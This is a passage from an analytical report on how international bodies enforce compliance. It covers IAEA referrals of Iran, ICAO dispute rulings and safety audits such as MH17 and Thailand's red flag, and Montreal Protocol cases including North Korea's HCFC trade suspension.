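Snapback therefore overcame the veto in law, but it could not make Russia or China enforce sanctions they considered void. Kossaify (2026) reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that the UN committee overseeing the sanctions was paralysed in September 2026.

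Snapback also reduced the access the IAEA had just regained. By 19 November 2025 inspectors had visited many undamaged facilities, according to Grossi's statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025). The next day the Board passed a resolution demanding full information about Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated, blaming snapback and the resolution.

### War and a second referral

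The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and the IAEA stopped almost all its remaining work in Iran. A ceasefire followed on 8 April. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum committing them to negotiate a nuclear agreement within sixty days. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), Iran would at a minimum dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, and the United States would end all its sanctions. Analysts quoted in Hussain's *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one* (2026) saw this as the same exchange the governments had made in 2015.

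The ceasefire broke down within two weeks of the announcement. Grossi said on 24 June that inspections would "indeed take place". Iran's deputy foreign minister said the same day that the country had no plans to open the bombed sites before a final agreement and practical steps to lift American sanctions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to three (Russia, China and Niger) with eight abstentions. This took a separate resolution because the Board had not ordered a report when it made its finding fifteen months earlier, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Russia and China had voted for referral in 2006. This time they joined Iran in a statement that the decision had no legal basis, according to Arms Control Association's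 *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). At a Security Council meeting on Iran on 27 October, Grossi again asked for access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto new sanctions.

By November inspectors had not entered any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Their only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, an undamaged power station that runs on Russian fuel. The IAEA could not verify 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which by its own measure would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. It believed more than 200 kilograms of this remained at one site. The agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

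### Whether inspections can resume under threat

Iran says that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime and that it cannot discuss monitoring while Trump threatens to attack its nuclear facilities again. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme and asked the IAEA to protect its secrets. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argues that holding Iran responsible for the disruption blames the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the Iranian state outlet Press TV.

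The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied on 19 November that there was "no current technical reason" to keep inspectors out and that the inspectors had long been ready to return. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the four governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". Grossi has also rejected the idea that inspectors need new rules for damaged sites.

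The Western reply may well be correct, but it does not address Iran's main objection, which is about being attacked. One of the four governments making the reply was also the one threatening Iran. American and Israeli planners could use a full account of where the uranium is to choose targets, and both countries have bombed Iran in two successive years.

Other facts make Iran's refusal of access harder to defend. Iran had failed to explain the uranium traces for five years before the first strike, so war cannot account for that breach. It also links access to sanctions relief, which would neither protect inspectors nor conceal targets. Iran's fear of attack is probably genuine, but access is also one of the few things it can still bargain with. The IAEA has suggested a gradual return through technical steps, which would test how much of the refusal is about safety.

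### What each measure achieved

Comparing Iran's behaviour after each measure shows how little it gave up in response to formal decisions alone.

| Measure | What Iran did next | How long any gain lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of referral, 2003 | Suspended most enrichment work and accepted wider inspections | 22 months for the suspension |
| First finding and referral, 2005–06 | Expanded enrichment and dropped the Additional Protocol | No gain |
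| UN and Western sanctions, 2006–13 | Kept expanding, then negotiated | No limits until the interim freeze |
| Deal, in force from 2016 | Kept to verified limits | 3.5 years for the limits, 5 for the extra inspections |
| Renewed US sanctions, 2018 | Exceeded the limits from 2019 | No gain |
| Second finding, June 2025 | Announced another enrichment plant | No gain |
| Air strikes, June 2025 | Apparently stopped enriching and shut inspectors out | Unverified |
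| Snapback, August 2025 | Agreed to resume inspections, then cancelled | About ten weeks |

Iran repeatedly responded to the Board's criticism by reducing access or expanding enrichment. It did so in 2006, 2022 and 2025, and in November 2024 it announced after another resolution that it would start many advanced centrifuges. Iran may have wanted to take some of these steps anyway and used the votes as an excuse. Even so, the IAEA was in a weak position because it depended on cooperation that Iran could withdraw.

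The threat of referral gave Iran a reason to cooperate, which it lost once the Board voted to refer the case. The referral may still have been justified, because a threat that is never carried out eventually stops being credible, and without the sanctions that followed, the other governments would have had much less to offer Iran in 2015.

The sanctions were probably necessary for the deal, but they were not sufficient. The renewed American sanctions of 2018 were also severe, and Iran responded by enriching more. The outcomes differed because in 2015 Iran could get sanctions lifted by agreeing to terms it found acceptable, including some enrichment, while after 2018 it had already agreed to those terms and lost the benefits.

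Air strikes did more immediate damage to the programme than any other measure, but they also ended regular verification of the uranium that mattered most. Israel's 2007 strike on Syria's reactor likewise left undeclared fuel hidden. Force can reduce what a government is able to make, but it also gives the government a new reason to conceal what it still has. In spring 2026, the US director of national intelligence and Iran's ambassador to the IAEA both said that Iran had not resumed enrichment. The IAEA cannot check this, and both governments had reason to say it, because Washington wanted to show that the strikes had worked and Tehran wanted to avoid more of them.

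Talks had not produced a replacement for the 2015 deal by December 2026, when the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reported further American scepticism.

### Outcomes

The two findings against Iran belong to separate episodes. The first episode concerns the secret work exposed in 2002 and ended when the Board closed the file in December 2015. Its label is "complied after outside pressure (temporary)" because Iran stopped following modified Code 3.1 again in 2021.

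This compliance counts as compelled, although less clearly than Iraq's. Iran had answered most questions about its undeclared activities by 2008, before the heaviest sanctions, but it cooperated on the rest, which concerned weapons work, only as part of the deal. A change of government could instead explain that cooperation, but secret talks with the United States had begun before the more conciliatory Hassan Rouhani became president in August 2013. Iran also kept to the deal while it had sanctions relief and began to abandon it after losing that relief, which is better evidence of motive than exists for Libya.

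The second episode began in 2020, when Grossi reported the unexplained uranium to the Board. It includes Iran's refusal since June 2025 to account for its stockpile, because both matters fall under the same safeguards agreement and the Board referred them together.

| Episode | IAEA response | Outcome | Compelled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, secret programme, raised 2003 | Finding, referral | Complied after outside pressure (2015, temporary) | Yes, by UN and Western sanctions traded for limits |
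| Iran, undeclared uranium and lost access, raised 2020 | Finding, referral | Still open | No |

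## ICAO: dispute rulings, safety audits and flight bans

ICAO can act against a government in two ways. The ICAO Council can hear a case that one member state brings against another, which can lead to penalties under the Chicago Convention, though ICAO has never imposed them. ICAO also audits how well each government supervises its own airlines and airports. The audits carry no penalty of their own, but other governments use the results when deciding whose airlines may land. The audits have changed far more behaviour than the cases before the Council.

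### Penalties for losing a dispute

When a state brings a dispute to the Council under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, 19 of the 36 members must vote for a decision, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The loser has sixty days to appeal to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, or to an arbitral tribunal that both sides accept. Article 85 sets out how to form a tribunal if one side has not accepted the court's statute and the two cannot agree on arbitrators.

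Under Article 86, a ruling on whether an airline is obeying the Convention normally stays in force during an appeal, but an appeal suspends any other ruling until the appeal is decided. A government that loses a case about its army's conduct can therefore delay the consequences for years by appealing.

Article 87 bars an airline from other members' airspace if it defies a final ruling. This would be a severe penalty, since the airline could hardly fly outside its own country. Article 88 suspends a member's voting power in both the Assembly and the Council. ICAO has used neither article. Members have lost their votes over unpaid dues, but under a different part of the Convention.

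### Nine disputes and one ruling

Governments have brought at least nine disputes to the Council since 1944, counting two parallel complaints by Qatar as one. Five of them concerned closed airspace:

- India complained in 1952 that Pakistan would not let its aircraft cross a border zone on the way to Afghanistan. Pakistan agreed to let them through the next year.
- Britain complained in 1967 about a Spanish no-fly area beside Gibraltar. The Council put the case off indefinitely in 1969, with the restriction still in place.
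- Pakistan complained in 1971 that India had banned its overflights after hijackers took an Indian airliner to Lahore. India challenged the Council's jurisdiction at the ICJ and lost in 1972. The two governments dropped the case when they restored air links in 1976.
- Cuba complained in 1996 that the United States would not let its airliners cross American territory on the way to Canada. They settled in 1998.
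- Qatar complained in 2017 that Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had closed their airspace to its aircraft. The four lost a jurisdiction appeal at the ICJ in July 2020 and ended the closure in January 2021, as part of a wider reconciliation.

In 2000 the United States challenged a European rule against older aircraft fitted with noise-reducing equipment, and the European Union repealed it in 2002. Brazil complained in 2016 about how the United States had treated two American pilots involved in a fatal collision over the Amazon, a case with no publicly announced outcome. The last two disputes are about airliners that armed forces shot down.

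In five of the first seven disputes, the accused state lifted the measure, although the Council never decided who was right. Council members represent their governments and take instructions from them, and they have preferred to let the parties negotiate. Filing a case probably helped some complainants by making the dispute public and setting a timetable. But each settlement also had a larger political or commercial cause, and none followed a threat to use Article 87 or 88.

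### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine as it flew from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, killing all 298 people on board. A Dutch-led investigation concluded in 2016 that the missile was fired from rebel-held territory by a Buk launcher brought from Russia, according to the Associated Press article *Russia appeals global aviation agency’s decision blaming it for downing MH17*. The investigators later linked the launcher to a Russian anti-aircraft brigade. Russia denies any involvement.

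Australia and the Netherlands took Russia to the ICAO Council in March 2022 under Article 3 bis, which forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. They wanted Russia to accept responsibility and pay damages, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025). The Council took until March 2023 to rule that it could hear the case, a decision that the Australian Foreign Minister's *ICAO Council Decision on Jurisdiction in MH17 legal proceedings* welcomed as an important step. Russia stopped taking part in June 2024.

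On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law". ICAO said this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members. The Council adopted its formal decision on 30 June, and Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September.

Russia mainly argues that the Council had no jurisdiction, because Article 89 of the Convention preserves states' "freedom of action" in wartime. As a fallback, it disputes the standard of proof, the handling of evidence and the attribution of the attack to Russia, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL). JURIST's *Russia files appeal against UN Aviation Council MH17 decision* reports that Russia also considers the Dutch-led investigation biased, blames Ukraine for leaving its airspace open, and suggests that the rebels had captured the launcher from Ukraine's army.

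Ukraine's failure to close its airspace may have been a serious mistake, but it would not entitle anyone to fire at an airliner. The wartime argument is harder to dismiss, because Article 89 covers neutral states as well as those fighting, so Russia can invoke it without admitting that it was at war in 2014. But it is hard to see why a neutral state would need the freedom to shoot down a passenger jet. In *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, Pezzano (2026) also asks whether a state that started a war can benefit from Article 89.

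Under Article 86, Russia's appeal suspends the Council's decision. The ICJ took two years to decide the Gulf states' appeal, which concerned only jurisdiction, so Russia may not have to comply with the ruling for some time. Even if Russia loses, the Convention's penalties would have little effect on it. Article 87 applies to airlines, and no airline carried out the attack. Russia could lose its voting power under Article 88, but it lost its Council seat in the 2022 election and failed to regain it in 2025, so it now has only its Assembly vote, one of 193. The families gained an official finding of responsibility from an international body eleven years after the attack, but Russia has neither admitted responsibility nor compensated them.

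The case against Iran is following the same course. Iran's forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom filed a complaint with the Council in 2024. According to the appeal papers published by the ICJ (2025), the Council gave Iran twelve weeks to answer and then three more, and Iran used the time to challenge the Council's jurisdiction. The Council rejected the challenge, and Iran appealed to the ICJ on 17 April 2025, before the Council had considered the merits.

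### How a safety audit works

ICAO launched the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1999 and had audited 187 of its 193 members by the end of 2024. The auditors examine governments rather than airlines. They check whether a country has an aviation law and a regulator with trained inspectors, and whether it regularly acts on what those inspectors find.

An audit has five steps:

1. ICAO selects countries for each year's programme according to earlier results, the amount of air traffic and progress in fixing known problems.
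2. The government describes its aviation system in an online questionnaire, which also determines the size of the audit team.
3. The team works through a standard set of questions and marks each one satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. Audits from 2022 to 2024 used 790 questions.
4. ICAO calculates a score, called effective implementation, by dividing the number of satisfactory answers by the number of applicable questions. A country with 700 applicable questions and 490 satisfactory answers scores 70%.
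5. The government submits a plan to correct the failures. ICAO checks the evidence later, either from Montreal or by sending a validation mission.

The audit questions cover eight elements of oversight. Five concern what a government sets up, such as laws and training, and three concern how it applies them through licensing, surveillance and resolving safety problems. At the end of 2024, governments averaged 78.3% for their basic aviation laws but 57.1% for resolving safety problems, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach Results*.

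A low score has no automatic consequence. A more serious finding is a "significant safety concern", which ICAO defines as a government letting the holder of an aviation licence or certificate use it without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international flights. For example, a regulator might certify airlines without checking whether they can maintain their aircraft. The finding does not mean that any particular airline is unsafe.

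A government has about fifteen days to resolve the concern before ICAO tells anyone else. If it doesn't, ICAO posts the concern on a restricted website for its members. For concerns identified since January 2014, the Council also approved publication on ICAO's public website after 90 days, to give the government time to seek help and correct the problem. FlightGlobal reported in the late 2000s that 188 of 190 members had already agreed to make their audit results available.

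To clear a concern, the government sends ICAO evidence of what it has done, and ICAO often sends a mission to check. A validation committee then decides whether the immediate risk has gone. Because the definition of a concern depends on what the government allows, the government may be able to end the risk almost immediately by withdrawing the certificates in question.

The Council approved this mechanism in 2006 but does not vote on individual cases. A country's allies therefore cannot block a safety concern by abstaining, as they can block a finding at the OPCW. Governments may also find a safety concern easier to tolerate because it is not a formal finding of non-compliance by a political body.

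ICAO can also declare a safety concern when a government does not properly answer a mandatory request for information. It sent four such requests between 2022 and 2024 and closed all four satisfactorily. Governments delay more often than they refuse. They postponed ten safety audit activities in those three years, and new guidance lets ICAO respond to postponements with a mandatory request and then, if appropriate, a safety concern. Even the most powerful members accept audits. ICAO audited the United States in 2024, when the country's aviation regulator was under criticism for its oversight of Boeing, and declared no safety concern, according to The Air Current.

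### How many concerns governments have cleared

Reports to ICAO's Assembly give the numbers for three periods. They come from ICAO (2013), ICAO (2022) and ICAO (2025).

| Period | Concerns declared | Concerns cleared | Open at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2006 to July 2013 | 43 | 26 | 17, in 12 states |
| 2019 to 2021 | 3 | 2 | 3, affecting 7 states |
| 2022 to 2024 | 11 | 5 | 9, in 6 states |

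The table omits August 2013 to December 2018, when ICAO declared at least two more concerns, in Thailand and Bhutan. Nine concerns remained open at the end of 2024, of which ICAO had declared eight since 2022 and one in 2018. Governments must therefore have cleared all 43 of the early concerns, all three from 2019 to 2021 and three of the eleven most recent, or 49 of the table's 57 (86%). The open concerns were in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

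The time governments take to resolve a concern varies widely. They resolved seven of the first 43 within fifteen days, but Thailand took more than two and a half years. In December 2012, ICAO found a problem with the way Haiti certified airlines, and it announced that the problem was resolved only in October 2019, according to ICAO's *Resolution of a Significant Safety Concern (SSC)* (2019). Bhutan's concern had been open for about six years at the last count.

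Clearing a safety concern does not always bring lasting improvement. According to ICAO's *Safety Monitoring*, in 2018 the organization began to monitor more closely countries that had removed the immediate risk without building the capacity to prevent another. Improvements can be lost when regulators lose experienced inspectors, go through political upheaval, or fail to hire enough staff as air traffic grows.

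Comparing ICAO's safety audits with its separate security audits gives a rough idea of what publicity adds. The security audits produce similar concerns, but ICAO shows these only to governments so that attackers don't learn of the weaknesses. Open security concerns rose from 19 at the end of 2021 to 24 at the end of 2024, and governments cleared only four in between. But they dealt with another 17 before ICAO posted them even on the restricted site. Governments seem to care what other governments know, and may act faster still when passengers can find out. The comparison is loose because security problems may take longer to fix.

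### American and European restrictions

A country can lose air routes after a poor audit because of Article 33 of the Chicago Convention. The article obliges members to recognise each other's certificates and licences, but only if these meet ICAO's minimum standards. When a country's oversight falls short, other governments have legal grounds to refuse its airlines. ICAO shares the details of each safety concern with all members so they can take whatever action they think necessary.

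The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated foreign aviation regulators since 1992. It puts a country in Category 1 if the country's oversight meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country cannot start flying to the United States. Those that already do can keep their existing flights under closer inspection but cannot add any, and US airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under US flight numbers.

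The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. The European Commission decides which airlines are on it, with advice from the member states' aviation experts. It can ban a single airline or every airline that a particular government certifies, and a banned airline must stop its existing European flights and cannot start new ones. In June 2025 the list had 169 airlines, 164 of them listed because of the country that had certified them.

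The FAA and the European Commission both rely more on ICAO's standards than on its audit findings. The FAA sends its own assessors, and it put Mexico in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023 although ICAO had no open safety concern there at the end of 2021. The Commission considers ICAO audits alongside spot checks of foreign aircraft at European airports, and questions airlines and regulators before it decides. An ICAO safety concern is therefore a strong warning to both, but neither has to act on it or wait for one before acting.

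This independence protects passengers if ICAO misses a problem or is reluctant to criticize a member. But a country can satisfy ICAO and still lose routes for years. The penalty is heaviest for countries whose airlines want to serve rich markets and has little effect on a country with one small domestic airline.

### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found that the country's regulator was certifying airlines without adequate checks. In March, Japan and South Korea began refusing new routes and charter flights by Thai airlines. Thailand failed to correct the problem in the time allowed, and in June ICAO put a red flag beside the country's name on its public website.

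The United States moved Thailand to Category 2 on 1 December 2015. The European Union reviewed the evidence the same month and chose not to ban any Thai airline.

The military government had already begun to reorganise. In October 2015 it replaced the aviation department with a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand. From April 2016 the new authority worked with the consultancy arm of Britain's aviation regulator, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *ICAO Lifts Thailand's Safety 'Red Flag'* (2017). ICAO also ran an assistance project. Every Thai airline that flew abroad had to requalify for its certificate, and on 1 September 2017 the authority stopped the international flights of a dozen that had not yet requalified. ICAO lifted the concern the next month.

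Low-cost airlines such as Thai AirAsia X and NokScoot suffered much of the damage because they had planned to grow in Japan and South Korea. The American downgrade did less immediate damage, since Thai Airways had ended its last American route a few weeks earlier. But it kept Thai airlines from starting new ones until the FAA restored Category 1 in April 2025, seven and a half years after ICAO had declared itself satisfied.

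Thailand is the clearest case so far of compelled compliance without war or economy-wide sanctions. Its economy depends on tourism, and after tolerating a weak regulator for years, the government rebuilt it within months of losing routes. It also grounded its own airlines shortly before ICAO lifted the concern, which is hard to explain without outside pressure. Foreign advice helped too, but Thailand sought much of it because it wanted to escape the restrictions. No one can say how much the published red flag added to the lost routes, because the first restrictions came three months earlier.

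Pakistan's case is more ambiguous. In June 2020, after a crash in Karachi, its aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's 860 pilots had suspect licences. The European Union suspended the national airline's flights within days, and the United States moved Pakistan to Category 2 in July. Dawn's *Pakistan asked to resolve pilot licensing issue* reported that ICAO declared a concern about pilot licensing and sent a reminder when Pakistan had not resolved it. The concern was no longer on ICAO's list at the end of 2021. The lost flights gave Pakistan a strong reason to act, and the airline did not regain access to Europe until November 2024. But Pakistan's own government had disclosed the problem before any penalty, so it might have fixed its licensing anyway.

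### Russia after 2022

When Western governments imposed sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, foreign leasing companies had to take back about 500 aircraft from Russian airlines. Most were registered abroad, mainly in Bermuda and Ireland, whose authorities were responsible for the aircraft's safety. In March, Russia passed a law that let its airlines keep the aircraft and register them in Russia. Under Article 18 of the Chicago Convention, an aircraft cannot be validly registered in more than one country. The original authorities could also no longer inspect the aircraft.

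In April the European Union put 21 Russian airlines on its banned list and the United States moved Russia to Category 2. ICAO declared a significant safety concern about Russia. It reviewed the country's evidence remotely in 2022, but the concern was still open at the end of 2024.

These penalties failed largely because they threatened Russia with losses it had already suffered. The European Union and the United States had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft weeks before, for reasons unrelated to safety. Returning the aircraft would have reopened no routes and would have crippled air travel inside a very large country. Russian airlines also kept flying to countries that had not joined the sanctions, such as Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Russia later reduced the number of aircraft in dispute by paying some foreign owners through insurance settlements, but it did not do this in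 response to ICAO.

A safety restriction is therefore most effective against a country that still has routes to lose and can regain them by fixing a specific fault. Thailand could do this by rebuilding its regulator. Russia would have had to give up much of its fleet and also end the war in Ukraine before its airlines could return to Europe.

### Whether audits make flying safer

ICAO's main evidence is a comparison between the actual number of fatal accidents and a projection. The projection applies the lowest fatal accident rate recorded between 1975 and 1999 to the growing traffic of later years. Accidents fell while the projection kept rising. Using the lowest past rate makes the comparison somewhat more cautious, but it still assumes that flying would have stopped getting safer in 1999 without the audits. Better aircraft and cockpit warning systems were spreading anyway, and ICAO gives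 them part of the credit. The comparison also has no group of unaudited countries to show how much the audits contributed.

Flight Safety Foundation (2010) reported that countries with poor audit results also tended to have the worst safety records. This suggests that the audits measure something relevant to safety, but it does not show that raising a score prevents accidents, since low-income countries may have both underfunded regulators and older aircraft.

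Repeat audits show whether governments improve after ICAO has told them what is wrong. Over the ten years to 2024, scores rose in 50 countries by an average of 20.8 points and fell in 39 by an average of 15.3. The average change was a gain of 4.9 points. In the latest three years, 25 results rose by an average of 11.2 points and 17 fell by an average of 17.0, a slight overall decline. Small differences mean little, because ICAO chooses whom to audit partly by risk and cut the number of questions from 943 to 790 in the 2020 edition. Still, these figures do not suggest that governments reliably improve from one audit to the next.

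Accidents can also fall while audit scores get worse. Between the end of 2012 and the end of 2015, average scores for licensing, surveillance and resolving safety problems all fell by about one point, according to ICAO's *Report on the Global Aviation Safety Plan Objectives*. Accidents in ICAO's three priority categories fell from 61 in 2013 to 52 in 2015, and deaths in those accidents fell from 138 to 46. A single crash can change such totals, so this is weak evidence against the audits, but it is a reason not to treat the score as a measure of safety.

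Flight bans are even harder to evaluate. Regulators ban airlines that already look dangerous, and some of those airlines close or move to other routes. Passengers may be safer because they fly with other airlines, even if the banned airline never improves.

The evidence that restrictions can make a government repair its oversight, as happened in Thailand, is much stronger than the evidence that audits or bans have reduced accidents.

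### Outcomes

For the disputes, "complied" means only that the accused state lifted the disputed measure, because the Council never ruled that it had broken the Convention. All five settlements are classified as outside pressure, which includes bargains between states. The European and Gulf cases each count as one episode, although several states acted together in each.

Only four safety concerns have enough public detail to label. They are not a representative sample, because the countries that attract the most attention tend to have large airlines or political disputes. Most of the other concerns ended in compliance, but the published totals do not show whether governments acted because they feared losing routes, because ICAO helped them, or because the fault was easy to fix. Haiti's label is based on an ICAO assistance project that was under way there in 2015, according to an ICAO report.

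| Episode | ICAO response | Outcome | Compelled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, Indian overflights, raised 1952 | No ruling | Complied after outside pressure (1953) | No |
| Spain, Gibraltar airspace, raised 1967 | Case deferred | Did not comply | No |
| India, Pakistani overflights, raised 1971 | Ruling on jurisdiction only | Complied after outside pressure (1976) | No |
| United States, Cuban overflights, raised 1996 | No ruling | Complied after outside pressure (1998) | No |
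| European states, aircraft noise rule, raised 2000 | No ruling on the merits | Complied after outside pressure (2002) | No |
| United States, Amazon collision, raised 2016 | No ruling on the merits | Still open, as far as is known | No |
| Four Arab states, Qatari flights, raised 2017 | Ruling on jurisdiction only | Complied after outside pressure (2021) | No |
| Russia, Flight MH17, raised 2022 | Ruling against Russia, under appeal | Still open | No |
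| Iran, Flight 752, raised 2024 | Ruling on jurisdiction, under appeal | Still open | No |
| Haiti, airline certification, raised 2012 | Safety concern, assistance | Complied after compliance assistance (2019) | No |
| Thailand, airline certification, raised 2015 | Safety concern, assistance | Complied after outside pressure (2017) | Yes, by lost air routes |
| Pakistan, pilot licences, raised 2020 | Safety concern | Complied after outside pressure (2021) | Not counted, motive unclear |
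| Russia, aircraft registration, raised 2022 | Safety concern | Still open | No |

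## The Montreal Protocol: compliance plans, funding and trade limits

Members of the Montreal Protocol usually deal with a breach by agreeing on a timetable with the government concerned and, if the country is poor, paying for much of the work. They have had the power to suspend a member's treaty rights since 1992 but first used it in November 2025, against North Korea. Most governments that exceeded their limits have come back within them. But the most serious hidden breach, illegal production of a banned chemical in China, never went through the formal procedure.

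### Yearly limits and data reports

The treaty limits how much of each controlled chemical a party may produce and consume each year. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so the limits apply to new supply and not to what leaks into the air. Most limits are a percentage of the party's own past use, called its baseline, and they fall in steps. Developing countries have later deadlines.

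The protocol first targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. It then targeted hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs and do less damage. Since 2019 the Kigali Amendment has added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. For the first two groups, the treaty weights each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP), with CFC-11 set at 1. The refrigerant HCFC-22 has an ODP of 0.055, so 100 tonnes of it count as 5.5 ODP-tonnes.

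Each government must report its figures by 30 September of the following year. For 2024, 170 of the 198 parties met that deadline and 194 had reported a month later, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025). By July 2026 only Armenia's figures were missing. The secretariat checks the reports against the limits and compares exporting and importing countries' figures for the same trade.

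### How a case proceeds

The rules are in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*. Together with the practice that has grown up around them, they produce five steps:

1. A case starts in one of three ways. Another party can complain in writing, the secretariat can notice a problem in the data, or a government can report itself and explain why its best efforts have failed. A government that did not report itself normally has three months to reply.
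2. The Implementation Committee examines the case. Its ten members come from all regions, serve two-year terms and normally meet twice a year. A state involved in a case cannot help write the recommendation on it.
3. The government submits a plan of action with yearly targets, and the Committee decides whether the plan is good enough.
4. The Meeting of the Parties makes the formal decision.
5. The Committee checks each year's figures against the plan until the party is back within its limits.

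The parties can offer assistance, issue cautions or suspend specific rights, including the rights to trade and receive funding, under the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V*. The Committee's task is to seek an "amicable solution", and it can collect information inside a country only if the government invites it. A secretariat official said in July 2026 that, as far as he knew, the Committee had never collected information this way.

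The Committee objects to weak plans. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines consumed almost twice its HFC limit in 2024, which it attributed to a volcanic eruption, the pandemic and a building boom. It proposed to comply by 2034, but members called this too slow. The revised plan sets a target of 2027, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). Import restrictions had already brought the country under its limit in 2025, but they caused shortages, and the country raised its import quota again for 2026.

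Israel's case shows why a government might report its own breach. In September 2025 it disclosed that it had consumed 4.33 ODP-tonnes of HCFCs in 2024, against a limit of 1.60, because a wartime order had lifted import limits for military and medical cooling. The order expired that October, and consumption for the whole of 2025 was 0.47 ODP-tonnes. Israel's annual figures would have revealed the excess anyway, so it lost nothing by admitting it and gained a chance to explain. This incentive doesn't apply to a government that is falsifying its figures.

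### Decisions and returns to compliance

The Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance by individual parties* lists 156 decisions on 74 parties from 1995 to 2025. The decisions outnumber the breaches because some record a return to compliance or only a suspected breach. Of the 74 parties, 31 appear once, 24 appear twice, and nine appear four or more times. Russia and Libya appear most often, at seven times each.

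At its July 2026 meeting, the Committee was following up earlier cases against eight of the 74 parties, and it closed one of them, Zambia's. The other 66 had no earlier case outstanding, although a few had new questions to answer. This suggests that about nine in ten of the 74 either returned to compliance or had never been out of it, assuming that the Committee doesn't drop unresolved cases without saying so.

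The time countries take to return to compliance varies too much for an average to be useful. Israel was back within its limit in a year. The parties closed Libya's HCFC case in November 2025, ten years after accepting its plan, and Kazakhstan's plan runs to 2030.

Many of the quickest resolutions come from correcting bad figures. Zambia had counted refrigerant mixtures and their ingredients separately, and its corrected data showed no breach. Of thirteen parties that the secretariat had flagged over their 2024 figures, six sent corrected data and two had their baselines revised. A high rate of return to compliance can therefore overstate how often parties changed their conduct.

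The Committee's influence over missing data is better documented. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*, reviewed 16 cases in which the Committee asked governments to explain why they kept failing to report. Four did not cooperate, but half of those questioned brought figures to the meeting or sent them shortly before. Mauritania also faced a threat to cut off its money from the treaty's fund for developing countries, and the results were almost immediate. Reporting data is a small obligation, but neither the OPCW nor the IAEA has achieved as clear a result with a penalty of its own.

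### North Korea's plan and the first suspension

North Korea exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019, consuming 72.27 ODP-tonnes against a limit of 70.2 and producing 26.95 against a limit of 24.8. In 2020 it promised to comply by 2023, with yearly targets that the parties accepted in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6*. The parties also warned that they could cut off its HCFC supply if it failed.

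| Year | Consumption target | Reported | Production target | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 58.00 | 58.03 | 24.80 | 24.81 |
| 2022 | 58.00 | Within target | 24.80 | Within target |
| 2023 | 33.20 | 57.76 | 0 | 24.77 |
| 2024 | 50.70 | 51.43 | 17.90 | 21.61 |

All figures are in ODP-tonnes. North Korea's targets for 2024 are looser than those for 2023 because it had promised to go further than the treaty required in 2023, and the treaty's ordinary limits applied again afterwards.

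The 2021 excess was trivial, and North Korean officials later called it a calculation error. The 2023 failure was real, since consumption barely changed and production continued. North Korea also did not answer most of the Committee's requests for an explanation. In November 2025 the parties suspended all HCFC trade with North Korea until it complies (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXVII/12*).

The trade figures raise doubts about what the suspension can do. North Korea's reported consumption in 2024 exceeded its production by about 30 ODP-tonnes, which must be net imports under the treaty's definition of consumption. Yet no party had reported exporting HCFCs there after 2021. Either someone was supplying North Korea without reporting it or the North Korean figures are wrong. If the first is true, the suspension depends on the cooperation of suppliers who were already hiding the trade.

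If those suppliers stopped, North Korea's consumption would fall to what it produces itself, about 22 ODP-tonnes. That is just under the 2025 consumption limit of roughly 25, but its production would still be more than double what the treaty allows.

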